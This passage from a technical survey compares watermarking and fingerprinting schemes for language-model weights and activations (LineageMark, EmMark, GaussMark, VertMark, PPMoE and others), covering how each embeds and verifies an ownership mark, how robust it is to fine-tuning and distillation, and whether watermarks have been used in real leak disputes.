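The method takes r, the hidden state of a text's last token in a middle layer, and measures its sensitivity and disturbance. Sensitivity depends on g, the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to r. Disturbance is how far r moves when the researchers imitate compression. Each operation a that they use for this does one of three things: it squeezes r through fewer dimensions, adds noise or drops a tenth of r's entries.

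$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[gg^{\top}\big],\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-a(r))(r-a(r))^{\top}\big]$$

The best directions u have a high ratio of sensitivity, $u^{\top}Fu$, to disturbance, $u^{\top}Cu$. A direction with a sensitivity of 6 and a disturbance of 3 has a ratio of 2, while one with a sensitivity of 4 and a disturbance of 0.5 has a ratio of 8. The second is the better carrier even though the model is less sensitive to it. Solving $Fu=\lambda Cu$ finds all such directions at once, and λ is the ratio for each.

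The owner skips the directions with the highest ratios, because changing them would harm the model most. The method keeps directions whose ratio is between 0.01% and 60% of the highest, then takes the top 8 to 64 of those. *LineageMark* selects its weights by much the same calculation.

#### Writing and testing the mark

Let U contain the chosen directions as columns, and let μ be the average hidden state of the unmarked model. Each text x then has a short list of coordinates, $q(x)=U^{\top}(r(x)-\mu)$. The owner draws one secret vector $v_j$ per bit, nearly at right angles to the others, and sets $s_j$ to +1 or −1. Fine-tuning on a secret set of texts then reduces

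$$\sum_j\max\Big(0,\;m-s_j\frac{v_j\cdot q(x)}{\|v_j\|}\Big)$$

together with the ordinary language loss and a penalty for moving q on normal text. With the margin m set at 5, the term for a bit vanishes once its projection is at least 5 on the right side of zero. The KDDI loss, by contrast, never stops pushing.

The verifier averages each bit's projection over the secret texts and takes the sign. To test for the mark as a whole, the verifier averages $s_jv_j\cdot q(x)/\|v_j\|$ over all the bits and texts to get one score. If unmarked models' scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the chance of a score above t is

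$$P=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\frac{t}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_0}\Big)$$

The assumption of a zero mean is doubtful. An unmarked Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.37, which would exceed the strictest threshold for DeepSeek-7B (0.69). An owner would need to measure the score on many unmarked models before quoting a probability of one in 100 million.

#### Results on five models

Every accuracy in the main tests is a multiple of one eighth, so these tests appear to use only 8 bits. The second column gives perplexity after fine-tuning, without the mark and with it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

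| Model | Perplexity, unmarked and marked | Bits right after LoRA | After quantisation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.30, 5.91 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.83, 6.20 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.35, 7.24 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.68, 17.25 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.52, 77.31 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

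An unmarked model would get all 8 bits right once in 256 attempts and at least 5 right more than a third of the time, so the bits are weak evidence by themselves. The score is better evidence. Llama-3-8B kept 79% of its score after distillation, although three of its bits had flipped. After LoRA fine-tuning, DeepSeek-7B still had every bit right, but its score had dropped from 3.75 to 0.66, which would just miss the threshold for one false alarm in 100 million.

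The watermarked models lost quality. DeepSeek-7B fell from 67.4% to 60.4% on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Llama-3-8B lost 3.8 points on a set of school science questions. The comparison models also performed poorly. In the distillation test, Mistral's perplexity dropped from 17.25 to 6.59, so the fine-tuning used for embedding had probably harmed the model, whether or not it embedded a mark.

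Larger payloads damaged the model much more. Perplexity rose above 150 at 32 or 64 bits, and the paper recommends 16 bits. SEAL's marks are much larger, at 64 bits, but SEAL gives each bit its own fact, while this method makes all the bits share a few dozen directions.

The paper's guarantees cover only attackers who preserve the model's internal representations, so they don't apply to a rival who distills the model by training a new network from scratch on its answers. The researchers also chose the number of directions for each model after seeing which number survived distillation best. For Llama-2-7B, 16 directions kept 7 of 8 bits, while 8 directions kept 4 and 32 kept 5. For Mistral, 16 directions kept only 2. An owner has to choose before release, without knowing which number will work well. The paper doesn't test whether the watermark survives merging.

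### Marks in the weights themselves

Other researchers still embed the watermark in the weights but have tried to exploit the size or structure of language models. *LineageMark* writes each bit into many matrices and reads it by a weighted vote, in which a matrix counts for more the further its projection is from zero. If three matrices give 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4 for the same bit, the positive values total 1.3 against 0.2 for the negative one, so the bit is read as positive. Fine-tuning can therefore flip the bit in several matrices without changing the result. The verifier needs only the contributor's key and the suspect model.

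Quantising a model compresses it for use on phones and similar devices, but also limits how finely an owner can adjust its weights to embed a watermark. A weight stored in 4 bits has only 16 possible values, so the owner can't change it by a thousandth. The weight-scoring scheme in *EmMark* was designed for such models. In tests on the OPT and Llama-2 families, it recovered every signature without reducing the models' performance.

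*Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* reports a very different result for EmMark, with Llama-2-7B's perplexity at 416 after marking. Yet in the same comparison the marked model scored 65.8% on HellaSwag, close to the unmarked model's 66.4%. A model with such high perplexity is unlikely to score that well, so the comparison probably didn't run EmMark as its designers intended.

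#### Using the symmetries of a transformer

The reordering and rescaling that can disguise a KDDI mark also work on transformers, the networks behind almost all large language models. A third change multiplies one matrix by an invertible matrix and its partner by the inverse. Fernandez and colleagues use all three as a watermark. They encode an identifier by choosing a particular order or scale for each customer, without changing the model's answers.

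Erasing such a mark is just as easy. Fernandez and colleagues point out that if Bob only applies a new random order, the mark in the scales and the matrix products remains. But he can also change the scales and the matrix products.

Guo and colleagues built their mark on an invariant so that it would survive these changes. In an attention layer, for example, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product.

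The same symmetries could also defeat the activation schemes. SEAL and Functional Subspace Watermarking both project the hidden state onto secret vectors, so reordering the numbers in every hidden state would leave about half the bits wrong. Neither paper tests this. The owner could undo a plain reordering by matching the columns of the suspect's token table to the original's.

#### Marks that show only a presence

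*GaussMark* (2025) adds a small amount of secret, normally distributed noise to the weights. The detector tests whether a piece of text is statistically independent of that noise, as text from any other source should be. The method doesn't slow the model down, and its guarantee on false alarms needs almost no assumptions. The watermark carries no message, and its main purpose is to identify text generated by the model.

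*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) marks specialised medical, financial and legal models by editing the token table. It uses the owner's identity and private key to choose rare tokens, and replaces the numbers that represent each one with a slightly altered copy of those for a common word in the field. The model then treats the rare token as a synonym for the common word. To check a suspect service, the owner sends pairs of queries that are identical except that one uses the common word and the other the rare token, and looks for matching answers. Embedding the watermark takes a few seconds and needs no training, but replacing or retraining the token table could break the link between the two words.

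### A separate mark for every licensee

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents the newest scheme, which is for models that companies license to many customers. Most leading open models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A mark in one expert has no effect until the router selects that expert, and a thief may be able to delete it with little harm to the model.

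The PPMoE scheme encodes the message in the router's choice of experts. Each customer gets a code of 16 positions with four possible values each, which allows 4.3 billion codes, or 32 bits. Each position has a secret trigger phrase, and each value at that position is assigned an expert. When a prompt starts with the trigger phrase, the mark makes the router pick the expert assigned to the customer's value at that position. Otherwise, the mark leaves the router's choices unchanged.

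Each customer's code has 16 positions, with four possible values at each. The owner trains 64 small add-on modules once, one for each value at each position. To make a customer's copy, the owner adds the 16 modules for that customer's code to the attention weights, with no further training. Modules that work individually can interfere with one another when combined, so during training the owner regularly switches on a random combination of 16 and corrects the interference.

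A verifier with the suspect model's weights can read the code in two ways. They can send prompts containing each trigger and count how often the router picks each designated expert, compared with the unmarked model. They can also subtract the unmarked weights from the suspect's and solve for the combination of modules that adds up to the difference. An embedded module should have a coefficient near 1, and the rest should be near 0. Without the suspect's weights, the owner compares the suspect's text with what differently marked copies would probably write.

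Liu and colleagues report up to 100% accuracy with access to the weights and at least 98.8% without it, on five models with up to 30 billion parameters. The scheme uses Tardos codes, which resist customers who average their copies. It assumes that the unmarked model stays secret, so it is better suited to a company that licenses its own model than to one that has already published it.

| Scheme | What the verifier reads | Message or presence | Payload |
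|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Hidden states for known facts, or token scores | Message | Up to 1,024 bits |
| Functional Subspace Watermarking | Hidden states for secret texts | Message | 16 bits recommended |
| *LineageMark* | Weights | Message | Usually 32 bits |
| EmMark | Selected quantised weights | Message | A signature |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Order and scale of the weights | Message | A customer's identifier |
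| PPMoE | Router choices, weights or text | Message | 32 bits |
| GaussMark | Generated text | Presence | – |
| VertMark | Answers to paired queries | Presence | – |

### Has anyone used one in practice?

Model weights do leak. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within days it was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to Liu and colleagues. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, blamed another leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. He described the leaked copy as quantised and watermarked, but didn't explain what kind of watermark it was or whether it had helped to find the customer. His statement doesn't show that a watermark has ever settled a dispute.

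Watermarks played no visible part in the recent public arguments over who made Solar Open 100B, Huawei's Pangu and Cursor's Composer 2. People relied on training records, a model name in network traffic and comparisons of weights. The papers above test models that the researchers marked themselves.

Wu and colleagues stress that an owner can't add a watermark to copies already in circulation. They propose a fingerprint built from multiple-choice questions instead. The owner searches for extra text that makes the original model switch to an answer it would normally be very unlikely to choose. Models derived from the original tend to make the same switch, while independent ones mostly don't. Across four model families, a derived model scored higher than an independent one in about 99% of pairings.

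Fingerprints work even better with access to the weights. In *SEAL*'s own comparison, three fingerprinting methods separated derived models from independent ones about as well as the watermark did, although each test involved only twelve models. An owner who only needs to show that one model was derived from another may have little reason to alter the model by watermarking it. Fingerprints can't distinguish identical copies given to different customers, so an owner who wants to tell them apart still needs a watermark that carries a message.
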